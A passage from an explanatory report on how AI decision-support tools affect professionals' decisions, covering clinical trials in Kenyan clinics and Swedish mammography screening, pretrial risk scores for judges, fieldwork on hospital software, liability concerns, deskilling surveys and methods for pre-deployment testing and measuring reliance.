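| Clinic with healthier patients | 8 of 1,000 (0.8%) | 30 of 3,000 (1.0%) |
| Both clinics | 98 of 4,000 (2.45%) | 70 of 4,000 (1.75%) |

The tool does better at each clinic but worse overall, because most of its patients come from the clinic where treatment fails more often. The Kenyan researchers' statistical model removes this distortion by allowing for differences between clinics. It also allows for differences between officers, so one busy officer with many failures has less influence on the result.

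In a related analysis, the estimates favoured the tool at 14 of the 16 clinics. This is weaker support than if each clinic's effect had been estimated separately, because the model pulls each clinic's estimate towards the overall average.

The adjusted figure is the better estimate, but it doesn't show that the tool helped, because the trial's results are compatible with anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more. Agweyu and colleagues planned a trial large enough to detect a fall from 2% to 1%, so they could easily have missed a smaller benefit. They also lost contact with 61 patients in the tool group and 29 in the control group. With so few failures, a high failure rate among the missing patients would have made the tool look worse.

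Contamination may also have hidden some of the benefit. A configuration error briefly gave some control officers access to the tool. More importantly, Penda had given AI Consult to half of its clinicians for an earlier study, which ended four days before the trial began. Unless the researchers kept the same groups, many control officers had just spent up to 11 weeks learning from the tool.

### Better notes and unheeded alerts

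The panel also reviewed the notes from 2,000 consultations. With the tool, the odds of a better rating were about 70% higher for the diagnosis, the treatment plan and the completeness of the notes. Some of this improvement may reflect better notes rather than better care, since officers could copy the tool's suggestions into the record.

The panel then examined 1,000 of the tool's red alerts.

| Panel's rating of the advice | | Officer's response | |
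|---|---|---|---|
| Definitely or mostly safe and appropriate | 91.8% | Followed fully | 19.5% |
| Neutral | 4.0% | Followed partly | 57.3% |
| Somewhat or clearly unsafe or inappropriate | 4.2% | Did not follow | 23.2% |

The panel considered 716 (71.6%) of the officers' decisions about whether to follow the advice unjustified. Officers rejected only 232 alerts outright, so in at least 484 of the unjustified decisions they had followed the advice at least in part. In most of these, the officer probably under-relied on the advice, accepting some of a sound recommendation and leaving out the rest.

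The officers may have had reasons the panel couldn't see, because they had examined the patients and the panel had only the records. The reviewers also read the tool's advice before judging the officer's response, so they may have anchored on that advice. Because the review covered only red alerts, it can't show how often the tool gave a green signal to a mistaken diagnosis and the officer, reassured, looked no further.

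Officers with the tool classed fewer patients as at risk of type 2 diabetes (50%, compared with 54%). Agweyu and colleagues suggest that the tool had recognised some of these patients as already diabetic. But this was the only statistically significant difference among nine comparisons of how officers managed particular conditions. If the tool had no effect on any of the nine, and the comparisons were independent, there would still be a 37% chance of at least one significant difference.

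The Gates Foundation funded the trial. OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, gave Penda computing credits and technical advice for developing the tool but had no role in the research. Two of the researchers held stock options in Penda.

### Fewer errors, similar outcomes

OpenAI had a much larger role in the earlier study. It paid for the research, and its staff helped to analyse and report the results. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, compared 39,849 visits to 15 Penda clinics, half of whose clinicians had been chosen at random to use AI Consult. (The group sizes in the paper add up to 39,579, and two swapped digits seem to explain the higher total.)

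This study's main results were about clinicians' errors rather than patients' health. Physicians who didn't know which clinicians had the tool rated the notes from 5,666 visits. They found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians with the tool. When staff phoned patients eight days later, 3.8% of those in the tool group and 4.3% of the others said they were not feeling better, a difference that could be due to chance.

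Fewer errors may not noticeably improve outcomes, because most of the errors that physicians find in notes seem to do no harm that shows up within two weeks. Korom and colleagues calculate that the tool prevented one diagnostic error in every 18 visits and one treatment error in every 14. Together with the percentage reductions, this implies that raters found a diagnostic error in about a third of visits without the tool and a treatment error in more than half. Yet in the later trial, treatment failed for only 2% of control patients. Alastair Denniston, one of that trial's researchers, points out in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* that many patients in primary care have illnesses that clear up without treatment.

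Penda also worked harder to get clinicians to use the tool in the earlier study. In the first month, clinicians with the tool left red-alert problems uncorrected in 35–40% of visits, about the same rate as the control group, for whom the software ran invisibly. Managers then coached clinicians and showed them how they ranked against their colleagues. The rate fell to 20% with the tool and stayed near 40% without it, according to OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025). The later trial added no such incentives, so its result is closer to what a clinic could expect from installing the software without promoting it.

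A clinician can sometimes clear a red alert by rewriting the notes, however, so the lower rate doesn't prove that patients received different care.

### Mammography screening in Sweden

The strongest evidence that a tool can help comes from MASAI, a trial of AI in Swedish breast screening, where two radiologists normally read each mammogram. In the AI group, software scored each examination, sent it to either one radiologist or two, and helped them find suspicious areas. AuntMinnie's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload* reports that this cut radiologists' reading by 44%, and that they found 29% more cancers without more false positives. A 44% reduction from two readings leaves an average of 1.12 per examination, so roughly one mammogram in eight still had two readers.

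Finding more cancers at screening isn't necessarily good for patients, because some breast cancers grow so slowly that they would never cause harm. The trial's main outcome was therefore the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers not detected at screening but diagnosed before the next screening or within two years. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. The group sizes in the table come from The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*, and the numbers of cancers were calculated from the published rates.

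| | With AI | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | about 338 | about 262 |
| Interval cancers | about 82 (1.55 per 1,000) | about 93 (1.76 per 1,000) |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Gommers and colleagues set out to show that AI would not raise the interval cancer rate by more than 20%. The rate with AI was 0.88 times the rate without it, with a confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The trial met its aim because the upper end is below 1.20. But the confidence interval includes 1, so the trial did not show that AI reduced interval cancers. Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women shows that AI improves* (2026) overstates the finding by saying that AI screening achieved a 12% reduction.

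Radiologists using AI found about 76 more cancers at screening than those without it, but the AI group had only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Because women were assigned to the groups at random, a similar number in each should have had cancer. Most of the extra cancers would therefore probably not have been diagnosed within two years if screening had missed them. Some would have grown, and finding them early may have spared women harsher treatment, but others might never have caused harm. The gain in sensitivity doesn't show how many were of each kind, because every cancer found at screening raises sensitivity, whether or not it was dangerous. A fall in advanced cancers at later screenings would be better evidence of benefit.

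Even if the extra detections helped no one, the radiologists did little more than half the usual reading with no sign of worse results. How the clinics used the software probably matters. Older mammography software added marks for radiologists to check on top of their normal work. In MASAI, the clinics also used the software to choose where a second radiologist would be most useful.

The trial measured only the net effect of everything the AI changed. Some radiologists may have missed a cancer because the software rated the examination as low risk, while others may have found one they would otherwise have overlooked. Two radiologists read each mammogram in the comparison group, so the trial doesn't show what would happen in a country where one radiologist normally does. Swedish cancer charities, regional cancer centres and the government funded the research.

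### A risk score for judges in Wisconsin

Judges in Dane County, Wisconsin, either release defendants on a signed promise to return or require cash bail. The Public Safety Assessment uses a defendant's age and criminal history to produce separate risk scores for missing a court date and committing a new crime, and a local formula turns the scores into a recommendation. Kentucky's judges received their scores under a law that also changed much else, but in Dane County the researchers could vary only whether judges saw the assessment. Court staff gave the judge a printout of the scores and recommendation if the case number was even, and nothing if it was odd.

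*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) analysed 1,891 cases from the first year. Judges released 705 of 948 defendants without cash bail when they had the score and 705 of 943 when they did not. The score may have made judges more lenient towards women and stricter towards high-risk men, but the researchers call this evidence only suggestive.

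Individual decisions could improve even if the totals stayed similar, since judges might release safer people and require bail from riskier ones. To check, researchers have to count two kinds of error: releasing someone without bail who then misses court, and requiring bail from someone who would have attended anyway. The second kind is hard to count because nobody can observe what that person would have done without bail.

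Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, show how randomisation gets round this problem. Let *p* be the share of defendants who would attend court if released without bail. Some of them do go free without bail and attend, and the rest have to pay bail unnecessarily. The judge's error rate is therefore

share released who miss court + (*p* − share released who attend).

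Nobody knows *p*, the share of defendants who would attend court if released without bail, but random assignment should make it the same in both groups, so it cancels out when researchers compare the two error rates. In the first-year data, 943 defendants had cases decided without the score. Of these, 218 were released without bail and missed court, and 487 were released without bail and attended, so the error rate was *p* minus 28.5 percentage points. With the score, the figures were 221 and 484 out of 948, which gives *p* minus 27.7 points. The judges' error rate was therefore 0.8 points higher with the score, a difference well within what chance could produce. The calculation assumes that showing the judge a score affects defendants' behaviour only through the judge's decision.

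Ben-Michael and colleagues found that judges agreed with the recommendation 5.6 percentage points more often when they saw it, but the judges' error rate did not change. Following the recommendations in every case would have produced worse decisions than the judges made, mainly by requiring bail from too many people who posed no problem. Judges who often disagreed with the tool were therefore not necessarily relying on it too little.

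*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024) reports the final results, which are similar. Seeing the score moved judges' decisions modestly towards its recommendations. Among defendants with a score of 5 out of 6 for new crime, judges released 45% without bail when they saw the score and 58% when they didn't. But new crimes, missed court dates, days in jail and racial disparities did not change significantly.

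Griffin and colleagues suggest two reasons. Defendants with high scores missed court only slightly more often than those with low scores, so judges learned little from the tool. Bail itself also seemed to make little difference. They estimate that only about 5% of defendants would behave differently depending on whether they had to pay. If bail has so little effect, even perfect predictions can't prevent many crimes.

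Contamination might also have reduced the difference between the groups, because the same judges handled cases with and without the printout. A judge who saw the printout for every second defendant could learn how a criminal record affected the score and apply the same reasoning to the others.

Clark-Bernhardt (2019), in *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance*, announced that the county's courts would receive the score for all eligible defendants in custody from January 2020, four years before the final report. Arnold Ventures, the foundation that paid for the score's development, also helped fund the research.

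The same score had the opposite effect on judges in Utah. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a trial there with 9,855 cases, in which judges were generally harsher than the tool. Judges required cash bail against a recommendation of release in 52.7% of cases without the score and 46.1% with it. A court therefore can't assume that another court's results will apply to its own judges.

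The Utah researchers also argue that a risk score estimates what a defendant will do if released, but a judge needs to know whether bail would change that. Some people would commit a new crime with or without bail, and bail might even make a few people more likely to offend, so a high score alone doesn't justify requiring bail.

### Harms that short trials can miss

The Kenyan trial enrolled patients for 12 weeks. Its reviewers attributed no serious harm to the tool, but the trial could have missed rare harms. If no cases appear among *n* patients, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*. For the 4,693 patients in the tool group, that is about one in 1,600. Penda's clinics receive nearly half a million visits a year, so that rate would mean about 300 patients harmed annually. Agweyu and colleagues report that a trial would need more than 100,000 patients to detect a modest change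 in deaths and hospital admissions.

A trial of a few months also provides little evidence about skill. In Korom's study, the share of visits in which clinicians with the tool triggered a red alert fell from 45% to 35%, which suggests that they were learning from it. They may have learned to treat patients better, or only to write notes that didn't trigger alerts. Because they still had the tool when the study ended, the results can't show whether they would do as well without it, or whether deskilling would follow the early learning.

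MASAI followed women for two years, but it did not test how well the radiologists could read mammograms without AI. Screening with AI required 44% fewer readings, which leaves trainee radiologists fewer mammograms to practise on. Researchers would need years to measure the effect on trainees' skill, and by then the hospital would probably have replaced the software.

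## Fieldwork, interviews and surveys

In the later Kenyan trial, clinical officers fully followed only about a fifth of the tool's red alerts, and the records couldn't show why. Researchers can often find out by watching people at work or asking them about it. They also come across problems that nobody had thought to measure. They can then use a survey to count how many people have the same experience, but only if they already know what to ask.

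### New errors from computerised ordering

Ross Koppel, a sociologist, started by asking junior doctors at a 750-bed American teaching hospital about stress and prescribing mistakes. Their answers suggested that the hospital's ordering software might be causing mistakes. Koppel's team then shadowed doctors and nurses, interviewed other staff and surveyed 261 junior doctors. *Role of computerized physician order entry systems in facilitating medication errors* (Koppel, Metlay and colleagues, 2005) describes 22 ways the software made errors more likely.

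One of these involved advice the software was never meant to give. When a doctor ordered a drug, the screen listed the doses the pharmacy stocked. If patients usually needed 20 or 30 milligrams but the pharmacy stocked 10-milligram units, the screen showed 10 milligrams, and some doctors took this for the usual dose or the lowest effective one. In the previous three months, 73% of the junior doctors had used the screen to find a low dose of an unfamiliar drug. A study of the software's alerts would have missed this problem, because it involved no alert.

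Other risks arose when the software was used alongside the hospital's older routines. Doctors had to renew approval for most antibiotics after three days, but the reminder was a sticker on the patient's paper chart, and doctors now worked mainly on screen. Most of them (83%) had seen a patient's treatment lapse unintentionally because of late renewal. The software showed allergy warnings only after a doctor had ordered the drug, which doctors said encouraged them to leave allergy checks to the pharmacists. The staff involved in the UCSF overdose similarly had reason to expect someone else to catch a mistake.

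The paper's abstract overstates how common the risks were. It reports that three-quarters of the junior doctors had observed each risk and that the risks occurred weekly or more often, but the survey covered only 10 of the 22 risks. For the eight risks with detailed frequencies in the paper, the share of doctors who encountered each one at least a few times a week ranges from 22% to 55%.

American Medical News (2005) reported critics' objections that the software dated from the late 1960s and that the researchers had studied a single hospital, which no longer used the software. Koppel and colleagues had partly addressed this in their paper, noting that the product had once held as much as 60% of the market. They also acknowledged that they had not compared it with paper ordering, which also causes many errors.

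Some problems with the old software have persisted in newer systems. In Koppel's survey, 55% of doctors had found it hard to tell which patient they were ordering for. *Patient safety incidents associated with EMR use*, a national survey of Swiss physicians, collected 65 reports of mix-ups between patients, including a CT scan ordered for the wrong person. Another 61 reports concerned crashes and slow or unresponsive systems.

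### Workarounds and lost conversation

A workaround is an informal way of getting a job done when the official way is too slow or doesn't fit the work. To record a drug at Koppel's hospital, a nurse had to stop giving out medication, find a free computer, log in, open the patient's record and enter the time. Nurses said they recorded up to 60% of their drugs later, often at the end of the shift. Doctors who knew this went looking for the nurse when they needed the actual time. Staff also kept some records, especially for insulin, on separate sheets of paper.

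These habits helped staff cope but made the hospital's data less reliable. Software trained on those records would partly learn when nurses had time to type rather than when patients received their drugs. Someone studying only the database would have no reason to suspect this.

Doctors can also trigger a tool's warnings on purpose. *Exploring Workarounds Related to Electronic Health Record System Usage* gives the example of ordering the wrong drug so that the alert suggests the right one. In the hospital's log, this would look like a prescribing error that the alert had caught, so the tool would appear to prevent more errors the more often doctors did it.

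Ash, Berg and Coiera (2004), in *Some Unintended Consequences of Information Technology in Health Care*, brought together their separate field studies in the United States, the Netherlands and Australia. They found two broad kinds of error. Some occurred when staff entered or looked up information, for example because an interruption made them lose their place. Others occurred because the software disrupted communication between staff.

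Fieldwork reported in *Order creation and communication in healthcare* (2003) found that orders emerged from discussion among doctors, nurses, patients and families. Designers had tended to treat an order as a message from a doctor to a nurse. A doctor who types an order alone at a computer may assume that the nurse has seen it. The nurse also loses a chance to mention that the patient has already had the drug or can't swallow tablets.

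Much of what health care staff tell each other never enters the record. Coiera (2000), in *When Conversation Is Better Than Computation*, argued that communication between people accounts for most of the information flow in health care. An analysis of ten large projects in Quebec, described in *Rethinking the electronic health record through the quadruple aim*, found that new technology left some staff feeling isolated, partly because they had fewer informal "corridor" discussions. It is harder to show that this harmed patients, because hospitals don't count these discussions and so can't compare error rates before and after they became less frequent.

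### Opaque advice in three radiology departments

Decision-support tools can also leave professionals unsure what to do with an unexplained answer. Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2022), in *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments*, studied radiologists at a large American hospital who used AI to look for breast or lung cancer or to estimate a child's bone age. In all three departments, the software often disagreed with the radiologist's first opinion without explaining why, which made the radiologist less certain.

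Only the lung cancer radiologists regularly took the software's results into account in their final judgement. They had developed ways of questioning a result, such as going back to the scan to work out what might have triggered it. The radiologists in the other two departments had no such practice and mostly disregarded the results.

All three groups had opaque software, so opacity alone can't explain why professionals ignore advice. The effort of checking advice may explain part of the difference. A radiologist can re-examine a suspicious spot on a lung scan, but a bone age is a single number for a whole hand and leaves little to examine. The study can't separate the effect of the radiologists' habits from the effect of these task differences. It also doesn't show that the lung cancer radiologists made better diagnoses, since setting aside poor advice may be the right response.

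### Unplanned work around a score

Duke University Hospital's Sepsis Watch uses machine learning to estimate which emergency patients have sepsis or will soon develop it. Nurses on a rapid response team watched for its alerts on a screen and phoned the emergency doctors about high-risk patients. In *Repairing Innovation* (2020), Madeleine Clare Elish and Elizabeth Anne Watkins describe how much the nurses had to do to make these calls work.

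Nurses were calling busy doctors, sometimes strangers, about patients the nurses had not examined, and a call could easily sound like a challenge to the doctor's competence. The nurses therefore read the patient's record beforehand to prepare for questions, timed the call carefully, and took care in wording the warning. Elish and Watkins call this "repair work" because the tool had disrupted the usual relations between nurses and doctors, and the nurses were mending them.

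The hospital's plans did not describe most of this work, and anyone comparing sepsis outcomes before and after the launch would credit the work's effects to the software. Another hospital could install the same model, send its alerts straight to doctors' screens and get much worse results. It would also underestimate the cost if it budgeted for the software but not for the nurses' time.

Interviews in Allegheny County help explain why child-welfare call workers were less likely to follow faulty risk scores. In *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*, Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022) observed and interviewed the workers and their supervisors. The workers compared the score with what the caller had told them and with their own ideas of what information the tool could and couldn't use. They had been told little about how it worked, so they formed these ideas mainly from experience.

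The workers also saw a mismatch between the score and their job. The score estimates the risk of removal over the next two years, but the worker has to decide whether the child may be in danger now. A worker can accept a high score as correct and still see no reason to investigate today's call. Counting every such disagreement as under-reliance would therefore be a mistake.

Some workers felt pressure from the agency not to disagree with the tool too often, so the agency's records may contain decisions that agree with the tool's score but not with the worker's own judgement.

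### Who takes the blame

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, even though they had limited control over it. The term refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. One of her examples is the crash of Air France 447, where public attention centred on the pilots' mistakes more than on the frozen speed probes or the automation that handed the pilots a confusing situation without warning.

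Elish argues that blame can fall on the person nearest to a failure out of proportion to their control, leaving the designers and managers who shaped the situation with too little reason to change it. That person may still have done something wrong. The Air France pilot, for example, raised the nose when he should have lowered it.

Professionals may expect this blame and change how they use a tool. For *It's still 100% on me*, Mansi, Kim and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 American physicians about a mock-up of a tool that recommends drugs and doses. The title quotes a physician who expected to be fully responsible for a prescription whatever the tool advised.

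The physicians compared the tool with the safety warnings they already see when prescribing certain dangerous drugs. They have to click to confirm that they have considered the risks, and the click becomes part of the medical record. They didn't know whether opening an AI recommendation would count in the same way if a patient sued, and this uncertainty would lead them to avoid looking at it.

The physicians had similar doubts about reporting the tool's mistakes. One wanted to correct its advice for patients with several illnesses, but feared that a ticked feedback box might be used as evidence in court. Another would email the medical director instead of using the feedback button. A hospital that receives few error reports through such a tool may therefore still have users who have noticed many errors.

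The physicians felt safer following the tool when an accepted authority backed its recommendation. They wanted to see whether a recommendation matched professional guidelines or their hospital's policy. One had testified in a malpractice case in which a doctor was liable after consulting a colleague and departing from the guidelines. This physician expected courts to treat a tool's advice like the colleague's.

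The table shows how a doctor might expect to defend each choice after a patient comes to harm. It describes the pressures on the doctor and is not a statement of the law.

| | Doctor followed the advice | Doctor rejected the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Advice matched the guidelines | Can cite the guidelines | Has to explain departing from the guidelines and the tool |
| Advice departed from the guidelines | Has to explain trusting the tool over accepted practice | Can cite the guidelines, but the record shows a rejected warning |

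Fear of liability thus encourages doctors to follow a tool that repeats standard practice and to ignore one that suggests something unusual. Yet a tool is most useful when it correctly suggests something the doctor would not otherwise have done. Doctors can avoid having a rejected warning on record by never opening the tool, but they then miss any good advice it would have given.

Fear of blame can also make a doctor follow advice without believing it, as may have happened with the Kentucky judges. Suppose the fracture software draws a box on a wrist that the doctor is almost sure is healthy. The marked image stays in the patient's record, so the doctor orders a CT scan in case the software is right. Training the doctor to trust the software less would not help, because the doctor already doesn't trust it.

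Mansi and colleagues recruited partly through their own contacts, and the physicians were imagining a tool they had never used with patients. The physicians' fears about the law may also be mistaken. But larger surveys suggest these fears are common. In its *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), the American Medical Association asked physicians to rank seven regulatory actions that might increase their trust in AI. Clear rules on liability came top, with 31% ranking them first.

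Employers seem to offer little guidance. Wolters Kluwer's *2026 Future Ready Healthcare Survey Report* (2026) found that only 27% of the American doctors and nurses surveyed knew of a published policy on generative AI at their workplace. Of those who did, 22% said their organisation had set out the responsibilities of clinicians and AI tools, or about 6% of everyone surveyed.

### Surveys about losing skills

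Lenharo reported that, in the same survey, 77% of doctors and 70% of nurses were worried about losing their skills through over-reliance on AI. The research firm Ipsos questioned 203 doctors and 152 nurses from online panels over four days in March 2026. With samples this small, the gap between doctors and nurses could easily be due to chance.

The question printed in the report is "How concerned are you about deskilling?" The report doesn't show the possible answers, so the figures may include people who were only somewhat concerned. The question also doesn't specify whose skills are at risk, whereas Lenharo's summary implies that the respondents feared for their own. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Wolters Kluwer Health survey examines AI use and concerns among clinicians, patients*, the report defines deskilling as over-reliance that weakens skills and the ability to spot errors. Someone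 worried only about colleagues trusting wrong AI answers might therefore be counted as concerned.

The American Medical Association's survey shows how much the wording matters. The association asked 1,163 physicians to rate their concern about each of three groups on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Loss of skills in | Physicians answering 4 or 5 |
|---|---|
| Current medical students and residents | 70% |
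| Colleagues | 40% |
| Themselves | 28% |

Much of the worry about "deskilling" may be about never-skilling, since students and residents are still acquiring their skills. The survey's headline figure of 88% includes physicians who were only mildly concerned. In another survey, reported by Diagnostic Imaging, 39% of respondents were concerned about over-reliance and a resulting loss of skills. The figures range from 28% to 88%, depending on the survey and the question.

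The respondents are one another's colleagues, so the difference between 40% and 28% may mean that some physicians underestimate their own risk or overestimate everyone else's. Those with less than ten years in practice were more likely to worry about their own skills (35%) than those with more than 30 years (21%), although this doesn't show that they were losing more skill.

None of these survey answers measures skill. Doctors may worry because they have noticed a change in themselves, or because they have read about the fall in detection at the Polish colonoscopy centres, which was in the news before both surveys. In the second case, using their worry to support the Polish result would count the same evidence twice.

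A lack of worry would prove just as little, because people can't easily see their own mistakes. In the Wolters Kluwer survey, 73% of clinicians were at least somewhat confident that they could judge whether an AI answer was clinically valid without consulting another source, but the survey didn't test whether they could. In the same survey, 77% said they verify AI output, but people can misremember what they checked, as some pilots did after the simulated engine fire.

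Surveys of pilots go a little further by asking whether a skill has already declined, not just whether pilots worry that it will. In the *Advanced Technology Aircraft Safety Survey Report* (1998), by Australia's Bureau of Air Safety Investigation, about four in ten airline pilots said that their manual flying had got worse since they moved to highly automated aircraft. Most also liked to fly part of each trip by hand to keep in practice. But pilots can misjudge which skills are fading. The pilots whom Casner and colleagues tested had more trouble with navigation and failed instruments than with flying by hand, and a survey about manual flying would have missed this.

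Professionals can also be right that a skill will fade but wrong about the consequences. In *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?* (Tanner, 2026), surgeon Nabil Chehade says he once worried that younger colleagues trained in keyhole and robotic surgery wouldn't know how to open a patient's abdomen when something went wrong. He says that 15 to 20 years later, surgeons can treat many of those complications without opening the abdomen. This is one surgeon's recollection, and the change doesn't help patients whose complications still require open surgery.

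## Testing a tool and its users before deployment

A hospital can test whether doctors notice a tool's mistakes by showing them some incorrect outputs, since asking them whether they would notice reveals little. It can do this before any patient is at risk, as part of a sequence of tests. *Agentic AI workflows in anatomic pathology* and *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation* both recommend running a new tool silently before testing how people use it. The table shows such a sequence for a hospital that wants to buy fracture software.

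| Step | Failure that the other steps would probably miss |
|---|---|
| Describe current work and measure unassisted performance | The software addresses a problem that the doctors don't have |
| Run the software on local patients with its output hidden | The software works on the developer's X-rays but not on the hospital's |
| Test doctors in simulation, with some advice deliberately wrong | Doctors follow wrong advice or reject correct advice |
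| Supervise a small pilot with real patients | The advice arrives too late, or doctors use it in an unplanned order |

### The starting point

The hospital first needs to know why it misses fractures. Software that marks X-rays may help if doctors overlook broken bones, but it won't help if they already suspect a fracture and can't get a CT scan. Watching people work can also reveal routines that a new tool would disrupt, such as the paper antibiotic reminders at Koppel's hospital.

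The hospital can then measure unassisted performance by asking its doctors to read past X-rays for which the right answer is known. The doctors should work without the new tool but with the reference books and websites they normally use. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) show how much this matters in *An auditable conditional-strategy framework for open-ended decision-making in complex lung cancer*. They asked 250 physicians to write treatment plans for difficult lung cancer cases, and scored each plan from 0 to 100 on how many of an expert panel's requirements it met. Physicians averaged 53.4 alone, 61.1 with reference material and 66.3 with an AI tool that drew on the same material.

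In a comparison with physicians working alone, the tool would appear to raise scores by about 13 points. But more than half of that gain came with the reference material, which a hospital could provide without the AI. Several of the researchers work for the company that developed the tool. The scores also measure how complete the plans were, not whether patients did better.

### Silent trials

In a silent trial, a tool runs on live cases while its output stays hidden from the people who decide. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes one for a model that used ultrasound images to predict which infants with a swollen kidney would need surgery. On a held-back part of the original image collection, the model had an AUC of 0.90, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. In the silent trial, which ran on new patients from August to December 2020, its AUC was 0.50, and it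 flagged every kidney at the threshold the researchers had chosen.

The new patients were younger and more often had a blocked right kidney, so the researchers first gave the model each patient's age and whether the kidney was the left or right one, but this barely helped. The main cause was the file format. The original images were JPEGs, and the new ones were PNGs. When the researchers converted the new images to JPEG, the AUC rose to 0.85.

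They had found this solution by trying several changes on the same images, so they needed a fresh test. They retrained the model and ran a second silent trial, in which the AUC was 0.91. A simulation might not have revealed the problem, because researchers prepare its images in advance.

*Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* points out that a silent trial also shows how many alarms to expect. In Kwong's second trial, the model flagged 97% of the 75 obstructed kidneys and 46% of the 636 others, or about 73 correct flags and 293 false ones. Only one flag in five was right, despite the high AUC. A clinic can decide whether that is workable before its staff learn to ignore the flags.

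The hospital can find practical faults at the same stage. *Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Early Disease Detection Across Modalities* lists missing data, slow results and an unmanageable number of alerts. For example, a sepsis model might depend on a blood test that the laboratory reports two hours late during the night. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* reports that researchers tested a chest X-ray tool in the National Health Service and used what they learned to choose its settings and prepare the safety documents.

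Hiding the output also prevents a feedback loop, because clinicians can't act on a warning they don't see. But for the same reason, a silent trial can't show whether the tool would save time or change decisions, as *High Time for Pathology AI* notes.

Silent trials have no standard method. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* cites a 2026 review by Tikhomirov and colleagues, who found inconsistent methods and no formal guidance. If a supplier says a tool has passed a silent trial, the hospital should therefore ask which patients the trial covered and what result would have counted as a failure.

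### Seeded errors

A seeded error is a wrong recommendation that testers insert on purpose to see whether users catch it. The silent trial is a good source of these errors because it reveals the tool's real mistakes on the hospital's own patients. Testers can use those mistakes instead of inventing errors that the tool would never make.

Suppose 40 doctors each read 60 wrist X-rays with advice from the software. For each doctor, the software marks a fracture on three healthy wrists, leaves three real fractures unmarked and is correct on the other 54 X-rays. The hospital gets 240 responses to wrong advice, although each doctor sees only six errors. Some doctors should see a given X-ray with correct advice, some with wrong advice and some with none, as in the most informative experiments.

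Doctors have to know that the advice can be wrong, as they would at work, but not how often or where. If they were told that there were six errors, they would spend the test looking for six errors. Afterwards, the testers should show each doctor which advice was wrong, so that nobody goes back to work believing a planted error.

The test can also cover the reasons a tool gives. In *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, researchers showed clinicians an AI-recommended insulin dose with scrambled reasons, without telling them the reasons were scrambled. Experts had first checked that none of these reasons resembled a rare but plausible case. If a clinician became more confident after reading them, that added confidence would have come from reasons that made no sense.

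A test can't detect over-reliance if the tool's advice is always correct, as in the Turkish chest X-ray simulation. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports using only correct advice to keep the study short, and acknowledges that real tools also give wrong advice.

### Scoring reliance

Testers can measure reliance by asking users for a judgement before and after they see the tool's advice. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) recommends recording the first judgement because it shows what the person could contribute without the tool.

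In an invented test, doctors judge 200 X-rays as "broken" or "not broken". They never change their answer when the advice agrees with it.

| First judgement | Advice | Cases | Final judgement right | Final judgement wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 140 | 140 | 0 |
| Wrong | Right | 30 | 18 | 12 |
| Right | Wrong | 20 | 11 | 9 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Total | | 200 | 169 | 31 |

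The informative cases are the 50 in which the doctor and the software disagree. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) describes two scores for them. Relative AI reliance is the share of wrong first judgements that users correct when the advice is correct, here 18 of 30, or 60%. Relative self-reliance is the share of correct first judgements that users keep when the advice is wrong, here 11 of 20, or 55%. The advice led to 18 corrections and 9 new errors, so the net gain is 9 more correct judgements in 200 cases, or 4.5 percentage points.

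The overall rate of agreement with the tool does not show any of this. The doctors' final judgements match the advice in 177 cases (88.5%), including the 150 in which they agreed from the start. Suppose a second group also switches to the advice 27 times, but corrects 10 errors and replaces 17 correct judgements with wrong ones.

| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Final agreement with the software | 88.5% | 88.5% |
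| Switches when doctor and software disagree | 27 of 50 | 27 of 50 |
| Relative AI reliance | 60% | 33% |
| Relative self-reliance | 55% | 15% |
| Correct before advice | 80% | 80% |
| Correct after advice | 84.5% | 76.5% |

A hospital that measured only how often users agree with the tool would see no difference between a group that the tool helps and a group that it harms. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) also reports how often users switch to the tool's answer when they first disagree with it, but that figure is also the same for both groups.

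Researchers define over-reliance in different ways. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) compares three approaches, which differ over cases like the ten in which the doctor and the software were both wrong from the start. A traditional count treats these as over-reliance, which gives 19 cases in the first group. The two relative scores exclude them, leaving 9, because a doctor who was already wrong may not have relied on the advice.

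The first group did nearly as well as possible with the information in the table, even though its self-reliance of 55% sounds poor. The software alone is right in 170 cases, one more than these doctors. To do much better, the doctors would need some way to tell when the software was wrong in a disagreement, such as a tender spot on the wrist that the X-ray doesn't show.

The scores also come from few cases. If a score is 11 out of 20, the true rate could plausibly be between about 34% and 74%. Doctors may also change their minds without any advice, so testers should ask another group to judge the X-rays twice without it. The test is realistic only if doctors will also commit to a first judgement at work.

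### A voice assistant in simulated consultations

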